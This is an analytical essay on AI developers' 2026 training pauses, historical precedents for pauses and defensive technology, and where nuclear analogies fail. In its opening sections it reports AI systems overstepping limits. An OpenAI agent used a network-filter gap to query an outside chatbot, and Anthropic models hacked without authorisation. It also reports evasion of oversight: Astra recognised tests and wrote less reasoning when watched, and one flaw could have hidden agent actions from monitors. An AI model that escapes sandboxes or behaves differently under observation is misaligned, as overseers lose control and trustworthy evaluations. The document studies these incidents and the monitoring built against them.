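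OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. This kind of training rewards a model when it succeeds at a task. The largest planned run stayed on hold, while smaller ones continued so that researchers could study how the models behaved. OpenAI was also cautious because its next model, Astra, seemed likely to reach the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model because it was too good at hacking.

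The engineers used the time to cut risky jobs off from the internet and from each other. They also built a new monitoring system, in which detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that the most serious alerts are false alarms. After that, the system pauses the work automatically, according to Fortune (2026), but according to OpenAI's own account, staff are expected to pause it. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computation needed for the monitored work, so it will keep costing money long after the pause.

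OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026) and released Astra in September. Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says the safety testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that they were testing it, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers informed OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe.

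On 20 September, about three weeks after the big run restarted, another OpenAI agent reached the internet. It was supposed to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using an offline copy of the web. When the search tool returned nothing useful, the agent found a gap in the network filter. Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) reports that the agent sent at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot.

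The questions were harmless, but OpenAI's safety case for the training had assumed that the model could not get online. The company stopped the run for good. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested its defences again by attacking them, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Sydney von Arx, founder of the safety organisation Nightingale, told Exame that the big question was whether OpenAI would find the root cause or apply a superficial fix and resume as quickly as possible.

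OpenAI ended that pause on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives its length as 11 days, which would date its start to the incident itself. OpenAI decided on the wider halt after the incident, so that halt was probably shorter.

Although the halt was short, it uncovered real problems. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments, and they succeeded, moving between systems and reaching the live internet through previously unknown flaws. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the web uses, so the repair also benefited people outside the company.

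It is less certain whether OpenAI fixed everything. In October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found in an earlier review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

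Anthropic's summer pause also followed unauthorised hacking by its models. The company had switched off the models' usual safeguards against hacking for a test, and in one case an outside contractor had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it stopped outside hacking tests and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning. It built a tool that blocks apparent escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had resumed most of the work by September.

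The delay Anthropic announced in November is different because no incident prompted it. Amodei stressed this in the essay that *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports on. The company wanted time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

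*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The post accepts that the start date did move, because the company mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Its stronger complaint is that customers still had the latest products during the delay, because Anthropic released new models on 9 November, ten days before it listed its shares.

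Rodriguez expects companies that show this kind of restraint to fall further behind their rivals in future. If OpenAI stops for a month today, its rivals gain about a month. But OpenAI estimates that its AI agents already do three days of work for every day that a human researcher works. If a rival's AI could do all the research by itself, around the clock and in thousands of copies, it might make several months of progress during a month's pause. A company would then have good reason to pause before AI can do this, or not to pause at all.

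### What the effective pauses had in common

| Pause | Length | Condition for resuming | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (1974) | 7 months for most of the work | A meeting to agree on precautions | Containment rules that the NIH later relaxed |
| Open letter on AI (2023) | Six months requested, none observed | Shared safety rules with outside audits | Public attention |
| Virus funding (2014) | 38 months | A federal review policy | A panel that saw few projects |
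| Virus funding (2025) | Open-ended | A new policy within 120 days | A missed deadline |
| Mirror bacteria (2024) | Open-ended | Strong evidence of safety | Scientists dropped some projects |
| OpenAI (August 2026) | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Stronger safeguards and evidence of alignment | New monitoring, then another escape |
| OpenAI (September 2026) | At most 11 days | A confirmed repair and further attacks on its defences | Repairs that outsiders had not verified |
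| Anthropic (summer 2026) | Several weeks | New safeguards | A tool that blocks escape attempts |

The 1974 halt and OpenAI's in September 2026 achieved the most for their length. Both had a narrow target, so everyone involved knew which work had to stop and could carry on with the rest. Few people had to agree, because only a small number of laboratories could do Berg's experiments and OpenAI needed nobody else's consent. Both also had a stated condition for resuming, and the people who wanted to resume could work towards it themselves. Berg's colleagues designed containment measures, and OpenAI's engineers looked for weaknesses in their network.

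However, people give up little by observing a narrow pause, and they may observe it for that reason alone. Nobody has tried a broad pause with a good condition for resuming, so we can't conclude from past pauses that one would fail.

The condition for ending a pause is harder to write for the danger that worries Amodei most. Engineers can check whether an agent can reach the internet by having other agents try. They have no equally good check on whether a model would behave well when it believes nobody is watching, and Astra's ability to recognise tests weakens the existing checks. A pause "until the model is aligned" could therefore end too early, because the model passed a test it recognised, or never end, because no test satisfies anyone.

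### Does a pause store up a jump?

Critics often object that a pause makes the eventual danger worse. Chips keep improving while developers stop training larger models. When the pause ends, developers can use the accumulated computing power at once, and models may improve abruptly. This unused potential is called an overhang. A sudden jump would leave safety researchers less time to study each new level of ability, and the public less time to get used to it.

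Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made this argument against the pause movement in 2023. She assumed that the computation a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, as it had between 2006 and 2021. After a pause of *t* years, a dollar would then buy 2^(*t*/2.5) times as much, or 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times after twenty. The same formula gives an increase of about 15 per cent after six months and 1 per cent after two weeks, so the computation a dollar buys would have grown very little during the pauses of 2026.

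The computation used to train the largest models has grown by four or five times a year, according to the research group Epoch AI, mostly because companies buy more chips and only partly because the chips get better. If companies kept buying at that rate through a six-month pause, they could afterwards train a model with at least twice the computation of the largest models before it. They would only reach the level they would have reached without the pause, but they would do so in one step.

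Heninger looked for such jumps in the history of other technologies. He searched several hundred graphs from two data collections for a steady trend, followed by an outside interruption and then rapid growth driven by an input that had kept improving. He found one partial match, the land speed record. It barely moved between 1939 and 1963, at first because of the Second World War. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and once somebody put one in a car, the record rose very fast for two years. It did not quite return to the old trend, and it soon stalled again.

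Optical cables were a better match in that progress paused and then fully recovered, but the cause was technical, as engineers needed three improvements at once before the next generation of cable would work. Heninger also considered Prohibition, when the United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become cheaper to make, but he could not find the cost figures to settle the question.

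He gives several reasons why jumps are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. After Asilomar, for example, the rules were stricter than before the halt. Investors and talented people move to other fields. A long AI pause would also slow chip development, because AI developers are among the biggest buyers of chips. He notes that even supporters of nuclear power, who blame regulation for its long slowdown, expect looser rules to bring back the costs of the 1960s, not the far lower costs that the old trend would have reached by now.

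Treaties limited the growth of navies between the world wars, a case discussed in the comments on a copy of the survey *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*. Heninger accepted that something like an overhang may have happened with the American navy, but not with those of the other great powers, and he thought that a navy's size depends mostly on the international situation. That is a fair answer about navies, but it is less reassuring about AI, because a tense international situation could also make governments hurry when a pause ends.

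The nuclear test pause may be a better counterexample than any of these, because the Soviet Union used it to prepare its burst of tests in 1961. Graphs of cost and performance would not show this, but it fits Belrose's objection that preparation continues while the visible activity stops. An AI developer could do the same by collecting chips and testing ideas on small models.

Heninger's survey is good evidence that pauses don't normally lead to jumps, but weaker evidence about pauses with a fixed end date. His main reason for doubting the jump is that temporary bans tend to last, which won't reassure someone who fears a permanent ban. His other reasons need time to take effect. An 11-day pause by one company doesn't make researchers change careers or chipmakers cancel factories. The risk of a jump is probably greatest if all the leading developers pause for a year or two but keep buying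 chips, since that is long enough to accumulate computing power but perhaps too short to drive investors away.

Lifting a pause gradually would reduce the jump. Belrose doubts that governments would manage this, because politics would decide when and how the limits were lifted. But the biologists at Asilomar managed something similar by letting the safest experiments resume first and holding back the most dangerous until they knew more.

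## When has building defences faster worked?

A pause is useful mainly for the protective work done during it, such as the monitoring system that OpenAI built in August 2026. Some people want to speed up such work directly and hold back little or nothing. Encryption and vaccines are good precedents for this approach, but missile defence is a bad one because it gave both superpowers a reason to build more weapons.

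### From Bostrom to Buterin

In a 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea of differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. He thought that governments probably couldn't prevent a technology with large commercial potential from being developed, but that they could influence the order in which technologies arrive. For example, he wanted defences against nanotechnology, in the sense of machines that build things atom by atom, to be in place before many countries could use it as a weapon.

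Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, argues mainly for speeding up protection. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), published a month after Andreessen's manifesto, he called his version d/acc and described it as a rebranding of the older idea with more emphasis on democratic values. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential.

One of his reasons for preferring defence to delay is that delay postpones the benefits of technology. Life expectancy has risen so much over the past century that even the world wars appear as brief dips on the chart, and he thinks another 75 years of progress in biology could raise it by as much again. He makes a partial exception for AI, which he considers a new type of mind that might replace people as the dominant species.

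He also thinks delay doesn't last. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues that unless a government is totalitarian, whoever finds a deniable way to keep advancing will get ahead. He accepts that nuclear nonproliferation has succeeded so far but says such strategies can't work forever. That may be true, but the nonproliferation treaty has lasted more than 50 years, which would be plenty of time to build defences against AI.

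His third reason is political. When attack is easy, people look to a powerful authority for protection, and that authority may abuse its power. Easier defence reduces their need for it. Switzerland's mountains helped it stay both independent and decentralised, and quick vaccines reduce the need to police people who might spread a disease. Buterin asked his followers on social media whether they would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years or controlled by one body with a ten-year lead. The delay won in all nine polls. The samples were small, and the results are better evidence of opposition to a monopoly than of opposition to delay.

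Buterin divides defence into four fields.

| Field | Main dangers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | War and broken supply chains | Satellite internet, solar power with batteries, missile interceptors |
| Biological | Natural and engineered pandemics | Vaccines, air filters, tests of sewage for new diseases |
| Cyber | Hacking and theft | Secure chips in phones, browsers that isolate the programs they run |
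| Information | Scams and falsehoods | Notes on social media posts that people of opposing politics both find helpful |

He separates the last two by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Nearly everyone agrees that someone emptying a stranger's bank account is an attacker, but people often disagree about who is spreading misinformation. He admits that some technologies don't fit neatly into either attack or defence.

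### More effort can help attackers first

The offence–defence balance is how easy it is to attack with a given set of technologies compared with defending against the attack. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) showed that this balance can change when both sides spend more, though people often treat it as a fixed property of a weapon. For example, a wall along half a border is nearly useless because an invader can walk around it, so doubling the spending to wall the whole border far more than doubles the protection.

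They applied this to software flaws. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, attackers find *A* of them, and defenders independently find *D*. The attackers can use only the flaws that the defenders missed, so on average they have:

usable flaws = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, attackers can use about nine that the defenders missed. If each side finds 50, attackers can use about 25. Beyond that point, more searching by both sides favours the defenders, because the number of flaws attackers can use falls, reaching zero when both sides find all 100.

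This calculation assumes that a flaw is harmless once a defender knows about it, but somebody still has to write a repair, called a patch, and users have to install it. If only a proportion *p* of the defenders' discoveries leads to installed patches, the number of usable flaws becomes *A* × (*N* − *pD*) / *N*. The last column of the table shows the result for *p* = ½.

| Flaws found by each side, out of 100 | Usable by attackers if defenders patch every flaw they find | Usable by attackers if defenders patch half |
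|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

In this simple model, if defenders patch half of the flaws they find, more searching by both sides helps the attackers, however much both sides already search. Defenders need to patch more than half before better search tools for everyone can start to help them.

A software patch protects only the computers on which it is installed. Microsoft released a patch for a serious Windows flaw on 14 March 2017, but many organisations had not installed it two months later, when the WannaCry worm used the flaw to lock files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The attack disrupted a third of the hospital trusts in England.

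Garfinkel and Dafoe say automation could help defenders sooner if attackers and defenders use similar tools. The two sides would then tend to find the same flaws, so attackers would have fewer that defenders don't know about. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. In reality, programmers keep adding flaws as they write code, so defenders have to find them faster than programmers create them.

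### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption as it did weapons, because it wanted to keep reading foreign messages. American companies could easily get permission to export software with 40-bit keys, but not with much longer, stronger ones. Netscape therefore offered a browser with weak encryption to foreigners and one with 128-bit encryption to Americans.

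There are 2^40 possible 40-bit encryption keys, or about 1.1 trillion. In 1995 a French researcher used about 120 workstations to find the key to a Netscape message in eight days. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try but adds almost no work for the user. Trying every 128-bit key takes 2^88 times as much work as trying every 40-bit key, or about 300 million billion billion times. Few other defences make an attacker's work so much harder for so little effort by the defender.

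The government tried to preserve its access in other ways. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but give officials a spare key. A researcher soon showed how users could get around the officials' access. The government also investigated Phil Zimmermann, whose free encryption program PGP had spread abroad, but dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. That year a National Research Council committee concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. In January 2000 the Clinton administration let companies sell strong encryption to most foreign customers after a technical review.

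The new rules made strong encryption legal to export, but most websites took many more years to use it. At the end of 2015 Firefox users loaded only about 40 per cent of web pages over encrypted connections. A non-profit service called Let's Encrypt then began giving website owners the necessary certificates for free, and browsers began to warn users about unencrypted sites. By 2020 the share was about 80 per cent. The old limits also weakened security long after they ended. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys of the 1990s, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them.

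Encryption also helps some attackers, including criminals who hide messages from the police and ransomware gangs who lock their victims' files. But hackers can also target spare keys kept for the police. In 2024 American officials discovered that Chinese hackers had broken into several phone companies, reportedly including the systems for court-ordered wiretaps, and the officials advised people to use encrypted messaging. On balance, freeing encryption was a success for defence. But the technology already existed in 2000, and the government mainly had to stop obstructing it, which is much easier than inventing a defence under time pressure.

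### Vaccines

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, even though Edward Jenner had demonstrated a vaccine in 1796. In 1967, when the disease still infected 10 to 15 million people a year, the World Health Organization began an intensive campaign to eradicate it. The campaign cost about $300 million, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

By 1967 health workers fighting smallpox had a freeze-dried vaccine that survived for weeks in tropical heat and a forked needle that used a quarter of the usual dose. They also learned that they could look for cases and vaccinate the people nearby instead of vaccinating everyone. This was possible because the virus had no animal host and its rash made patients easy to recognise. Few other diseases have both traits, and smallpox is still the only human disease that people have eradicated.

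Eradicating smallpox also made it a better weapon, because countries stopped vaccinating and their populations gradually lost their immunity. The Soviet Union had proposed the eradication campaign and supplied much of the vaccine. According to Ken Alibek, who helped to run the secret Soviet weapons programme before he moved to America, the Soviet Union also stockpiled tonnes of the virus.

Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna had designed a vaccine two days later. The first volunteer received it in March. Britain authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine on 2 December, less than 11 months after the genome was published. The previous record for a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s.

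Testing took most of those 11 months. Scientists already understood the virus's spike protein from work on related diseases, and they had been developing the mRNA technique for decades. The American government's Operation Warp Speed spent about $18 billion, partly to pay companies to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so companies could build factories during the trials instead of afterwards. The programme saved time mostly by accepting this financial risk, and it still required large trials. Pfizer's main trial included more than 43,000 people.

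Estimates of how many lives the Covid vaccines saved vary widely. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London calculated in 2022 that the vaccines had prevented about 14 million deaths in their first year, or nearly 20 million including deaths that countries had not officially attributed to Covid. In 2025 John Ioannidis and colleagues put the number at only about 2.5 million over more than three years, largely because they assumed the virus was less deadly. Even the lower estimate is far more than the number of people the vaccines harmed.

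The Covid-19 vaccination programme worked extremely well by historical standards, but it responded to a disaster already under way. Official counts had reached about 1.5 million deaths before the first vaccinations outside trials, and poor countries then waited much longer for vaccines than rich ones. Watson and colleagues estimated that low-income countries could have prevented 45 per cent more deaths if they had vaccinated a fifth of their people in the first year, as planned.

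### Missile defence

In the 1960s the Soviet Union began to surround Moscow with interceptor missiles, and the United States planned its own system. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, warned in 1967 that a large system against Soviet missiles would fail because the Soviet Union would respond with more missiles. In the same speech he announced a smaller system, aimed at China.

The arithmetic supports his warning. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a standard formula in which defenders share *D* interceptors evenly among *A* incoming missiles, and each interceptor has a probability *P* of destroying its target. If every missile that gets through hits its target, the expected number of hits is:

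hits = *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

Suppose each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance (*P*) of stopping a missile, and defenders fire two at each missile. Nine per cent of the missiles get through. On average, that means about one hit from 10 missiles but 90 from 1,000, even though the defenders now have 2,000 interceptors. With nuclear warheads, 90 hits would destroy a country. The defenders would need six interceptors for each of the 1,000 missiles to bring the expected number of hits below one, and attackers can confuse interceptors with cheap decoys. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that more spending on both sides probably favours the attacker at every level of spending, because some interceptors would get in each other's way if defenders filled the sky with them.

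The United States developed missiles with several warheads partly to overwhelm Soviet defences, and deployed the first in 1970. Britain spent about £1 billion on decoys and other changes to get its submarine missiles past the 64 interceptors around Moscow. In 1972 the superpowers agreed to limit themselves to two defensive sites each, with 100 interceptors per site, and in 1974 they reduced the limit to one site each. The only American site, in North Dakota, cost about $6 billion. The House of Representatives voted to close it the day after it became fully operational in 1975.

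Missile defence was only one cause of the growth in arsenals. The United States kept adding warheads after the treaty had removed the need to overwhelm a large Soviet defence, because more warheads also let it threaten more targets. But defence did give supporters of new weapons a good argument, and it continued to do so after the United States left the treaty in 2002. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as a response to that decision.

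Defence against smaller weapons has worked better. Israel says its Iron Dome system destroys about 90 per cent of the rockets it tries to intercept. The system ignores rockets heading for open ground. A rocket that gets through may kill several people but can't destroy a city, so an imperfect defence can be valuable when each failure does limited damage. But even a purely protective system can alarm a rival that relies on the threat of retaliation for its safety.

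### Early access to AI models that find flaws

In 2026 two AI companies tried to give defenders a head start. On 7 April Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing with Apple, Google, Microsoft and other organisations. Anthropic had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It gave access to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software, and did not release the model to the public. On 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners and predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within six to twelve months.

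The early results were impressive. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Security firms and Anthropic staff checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical in these projects, and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated.

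Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. By then Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to the open-source projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. The company pointed out that this was early in the usual 90 days before flaws are published. But some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

Their workload is one reason. A report covered in Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* found that 11 of 23 critical projects had only one or two maintainers, many of them volunteers. Writing the patch for them doesn't fully solve the problem. Phil Estes, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, says in *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs* that the tricky step is getting a project to accept a fix, because open source has always depended on personal trust.

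The ratio had not improved by November. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has tracked the project from the start as a sceptic. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts 37,966 open-source findings in Anthropic's records and only 217 marked as fixed. Between the September and November updates, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. It also marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates of previously reported flaws.

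The total of 37,966 makes the repair rate look worse than it is, because nobody has checked most of those findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 4,866 flaws were with maintainers and still unfixed. Another 217 had been fixed, which is about 4 per cent of the two groups combined. Some repairs are also missing from Anthropic's records. Garrity has found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the public catalogue of software flaws, about twice as many as the company lists as fixed. But even if the repair rate were several times higher, it would be far below the one half that the simple model requires.

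The quality of the reports also varies. In October Anthropic said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, and it began letting maintainers request scans and check the results themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 that had been assessed or published by early November, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor and nine were still undecided. That is much worse than the 94.2 per cent accuracy Anthropic claims, though curl is only one project and its code may contain fewer flaws than most.

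Garrity notes that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could equally mean that defenders found the flaws in time. Nobody can tell these explanations apart without knowing what attackers would have found on their own.

MacRumors' *OpenAI's New Daybreak Platform Uses GPT-5.5 to Find Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched its own programme, Daybreak, in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* reports that OpenAI later gave a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to defenders whose identity it had verified. OpenAI's models found a 23-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. They also found one in Firefox that Mozilla patched two days before a hacking contest in Berlin. Five of the six entrants registered to attack Firefox then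 withdrew (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The timing suggests that their attacks depended on that flaw, in which case defenders fixed a flaw that skilled attackers had already found.

OpenAI says human reviewers have marked more than 70,000 findings from its scanning tool as fixed. This figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 217, because it comes from OpenAI itself and covers tens of thousands of codebases whose owners may be fixing their own software. Anthropic's customers also worked faster on their own code, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a less capable public model. Unlike volunteers, a company's engineers can be ordered to install a fix.

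Money can help with that. Red Hat, which sells support for open-source software, and its parent IBM have backed Lightwell, a project to fix flaws in open-source code, with $5 billion. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*, the project's engineers have fixed more than 400 new flaws in widely used Java code since June. They also adapt the fixes to the old versions that customers still run, which removes one common reason for not installing a patch.

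So far, early access has clearly protected software whose owners can repair it themselves, such as Firefox. It is still unclear whether it has protected open-source software. Anthropic's records already list many unrepaired flaws, and anyone with a comparable model could find many of the same ones.

### When attack is faster

Biology is the hardest field for defenders. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had reconstructed horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, for about $100,000, using DNA ordered by post. Horsepox is not known to be dangerous to people, but similar methods could produce viruses that are. A vaccine programme costs billions and has to reach much of the world's population. The fastest one so far took almost 11 months to produce an authorised vaccine. The Omicron variant of Covid was causing most new infections in Britain and the United States about a month after it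 was first reported. Even a vaccine developed within 100 days, the international goal, would come too late for a disease that spreads that fast.

Defenders can partly avoid this race by preparing measures that work against almost any airborne disease. Buterin recommends air filters, better ventilation and a type of ultraviolet light that kills germs in occupied rooms. Building owners can install these before anyone knows what the next virus will be, and the equipment gives an attacker little help. The drawback is that somebody has to pay to equip millions of buildings during years without an outbreak.

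Infrastructure has a similar problem. Power stations, waterworks and hospitals often run old equipment that operators can't easily switch off for an update, and some of it will remain in use for decades. Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and does catastrophic damage, which would give them a financial reason to secure it. But liability works slowly, since most owners change their habits only after they see someone else pay damages.

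He found especially convincing the objection to his 2023 essay that defensive acceleration might work if very powerful AI is 50 years away, but not if it is five years away. He therefore accepts in his 2025 essay that faster defence may need some regulation alongside it, including a temporary cut in the world's computing power in an emergency.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, offers a less drastic way to gain time. She points out that a task that needs a world-class computing centre today may run on a good laptop in a couple of years. Keeping the ability from criminals and terrorists forever would therefore require more and more surveillance and still fail. But defenders know what is coming during what Toner calls an adaptation buffer, the period between the first model with that ability and wide access to it.

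She proposes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers could delay the open release of models with dangerous new abilities, and researchers could get better at predicting those abilities, so that preparation starts earlier. Governments and companies would use the time to train infrastructure operators, stockpile protective equipment, watch for outbreaks and check orders for dangerous DNA. Much of this work doesn't require AI.

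A buffer is useful only in proportion to how long the defence takes. The time between a harmful ability becoming widely available and an adequate defence being in place is the exposure gap, so:

exposure gap = time needed to prepare − length of the buffer

With Covid the buffer was practically zero, and the gap was about a year for people in rich countries and longer elsewhere. Anthropic's forecast implies a buffer of roughly eight to fourteen months from April 2026. That is long enough for Mozilla to patch a browser that updates itself, but probably too short for a water company to replace its control system. Toner writes that her strategy may not prevent catastrophic attacks if AI advances very fast or infrastructure proves extremely hard to overhaul. She is also less confident that it would help against AI systems that escape human control, because people have experience adapting to dangerous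 tools but not to machines more capable than themselves.

### The conditions for success

The four cases suggest that a defence succeeds only if it exists or is close to existing, people can deploy it widely, and it strengthens defenders more than attackers.

| Defence | Did it exist? | Did it reach the people at risk? | Could attackers answer it or use it themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong encryption | Yes | Most of the web by 2020 | Criminals used it too, but could not break it |
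| Smallpox vaccine | Yes, since 1796 | Yes, within about ten years of the 1967 campaign | Only after vaccination stopped |
| Covid-19 vaccines | After 11 months | Rich countries first | New variants partly evaded it |
| Missile defence | Partly | One site in each country | Yes, with more warheads and decoys |
| AI that finds software flaws | Yes | Quickly where owners patch their own code, slowly in open source | Yes, once they have a similar model |

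Money and urgency helped most with the first two conditions. Operation Warp Speed got vaccines into production early, and the smallpox campaign delivered an old vaccine to places that lacked it. More spending could not meet the third condition for missile defence, because attackers could counter the defences more cheaply.

AI models that find software flaws are a mixed case. A longer encryption key permanently favours the defender, but the same AI model can find flaws for people who want to repair them or exploit them. Early access gives defenders an advantage only until attackers get a similar model. Any flaw that defenders have found but not repaired by then is still open to attack. More money for people who write and install patches would therefore probably do more good now than a better model for finding flaws.

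## Where do the comparisons with AI fail?

A difference between AI and another technology weakens a comparison only if it affects the outcome being predicted. Critics of the nuclear comparison usually object that AI is too different from the bomb for the history to be useful, and some say the same about cars. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found the same objections recurring.

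The table sets out eight differences that might matter.

| Feature | Cars | Nuclear power | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many unrelated uses | No | No | No | Yes |
| Making another copy | Needs a factory | Takes years of construction | Needs scarce uranium or plutonium | Takes hours |
| Civil and military uses | Easy to separate | Separable with inspections | All military | Very hard to separate |
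| Who leads development | Companies | Companies and states | States | Companies |
| Event that made the danger plain | None, deaths mounted slowly | Chernobyl, in some countries | Hiroshima | None so far |
| Main safety rules | Decades after mass use | Before mass use | Treaty after 25 years | Partial, while models change within months |
| Acts without instructions | No | No | No | Sometimes |
| Worst failure | Society survives | Society survives | Perhaps no recovery | Disputed |

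### Many uses, civil and military

Nuclear technology has two main uses, bombs and power. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) points out that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology that people can apply to almost any kind of work. Pausing it would therefore sacrifice more than halting work on one weapon, because progress in medicine, education and software would all stop at once. The essay recommends governing AI through bodies like the American drug regulator or the international aviation organisation. Such bodies suit a model that recommends drug doses, but they are less suited to a general ability such as breaking into computers. A model keeps that ability whether its customer is a hospital or a bank, so no single regulator is responsible for it.

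The same essay argues that a country either has the bomb or doesn't, and that even a crude one transforms its position. AI has no such threshold, since a better model is simply more useful than a worse one, so a treaty has no obvious limit to enforce. The lack of a threshold also weakens the argument that whoever pauses loses everything, because a country six months behind in AI still has most of the benefits. The essay allows that AI far more capable than people might create a threshold by giving whoever built it first a lasting advantage.

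Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that civil and military uses are much easier to separate for nuclear technology than for AI. A country can run an ordinary reactor on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, and the United States has sought such arrangements with nearly 50 countries. An AI model can't be limited to peaceful uses in this way, because a model that helps chemists design a medicine may also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

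Comparisons between AI and nuclear energy often overstate how clearly peaceful nuclear work can be distinguished from military work. France separates plutonium commercially and burns it in its power stations, contrary to the claim that separating plutonium has no peaceful purpose. The contrast with AI still largely holds, because inspectors can measure what a nuclear plant produces, whereas a harmful request to an AI model may differ from a harmless one only in what the user plans to do with the answer. A ban on military AI alone would therefore be very hard to verify.

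This difference supports neither a general pause nor faster defence. Klyman and Piliero would instead limit how states behave. Their examples include the 2015 pledge by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal trade secrets by hacking, though American officials later accused China of breaking it. A more promising example is an agreement that obliged the American and Soviet navies to warn each other of dangerous manoeuvres. Governments could adapt it to require notice of large AI training runs.

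### Copying a model

A reactor or a few thousand centrifuges would be difficult to move across a border unnoticed. A trained model, by contrast, is a file. A model of a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk and takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. Once a developer has released such a file, nobody can recall it. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove its safeguards with a little further training.

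Nuclear secrets also leaked, and Vermeer (2024) notes in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research institute RAND, that each loss was irreversible. But a country that stole a bomb design still had to make the uranium or plutonium, so governments concentrated on controlling those materials. A stolen AI model is more like a finished bomb that the thief can duplicate, though running many copies takes a lot of hardware.

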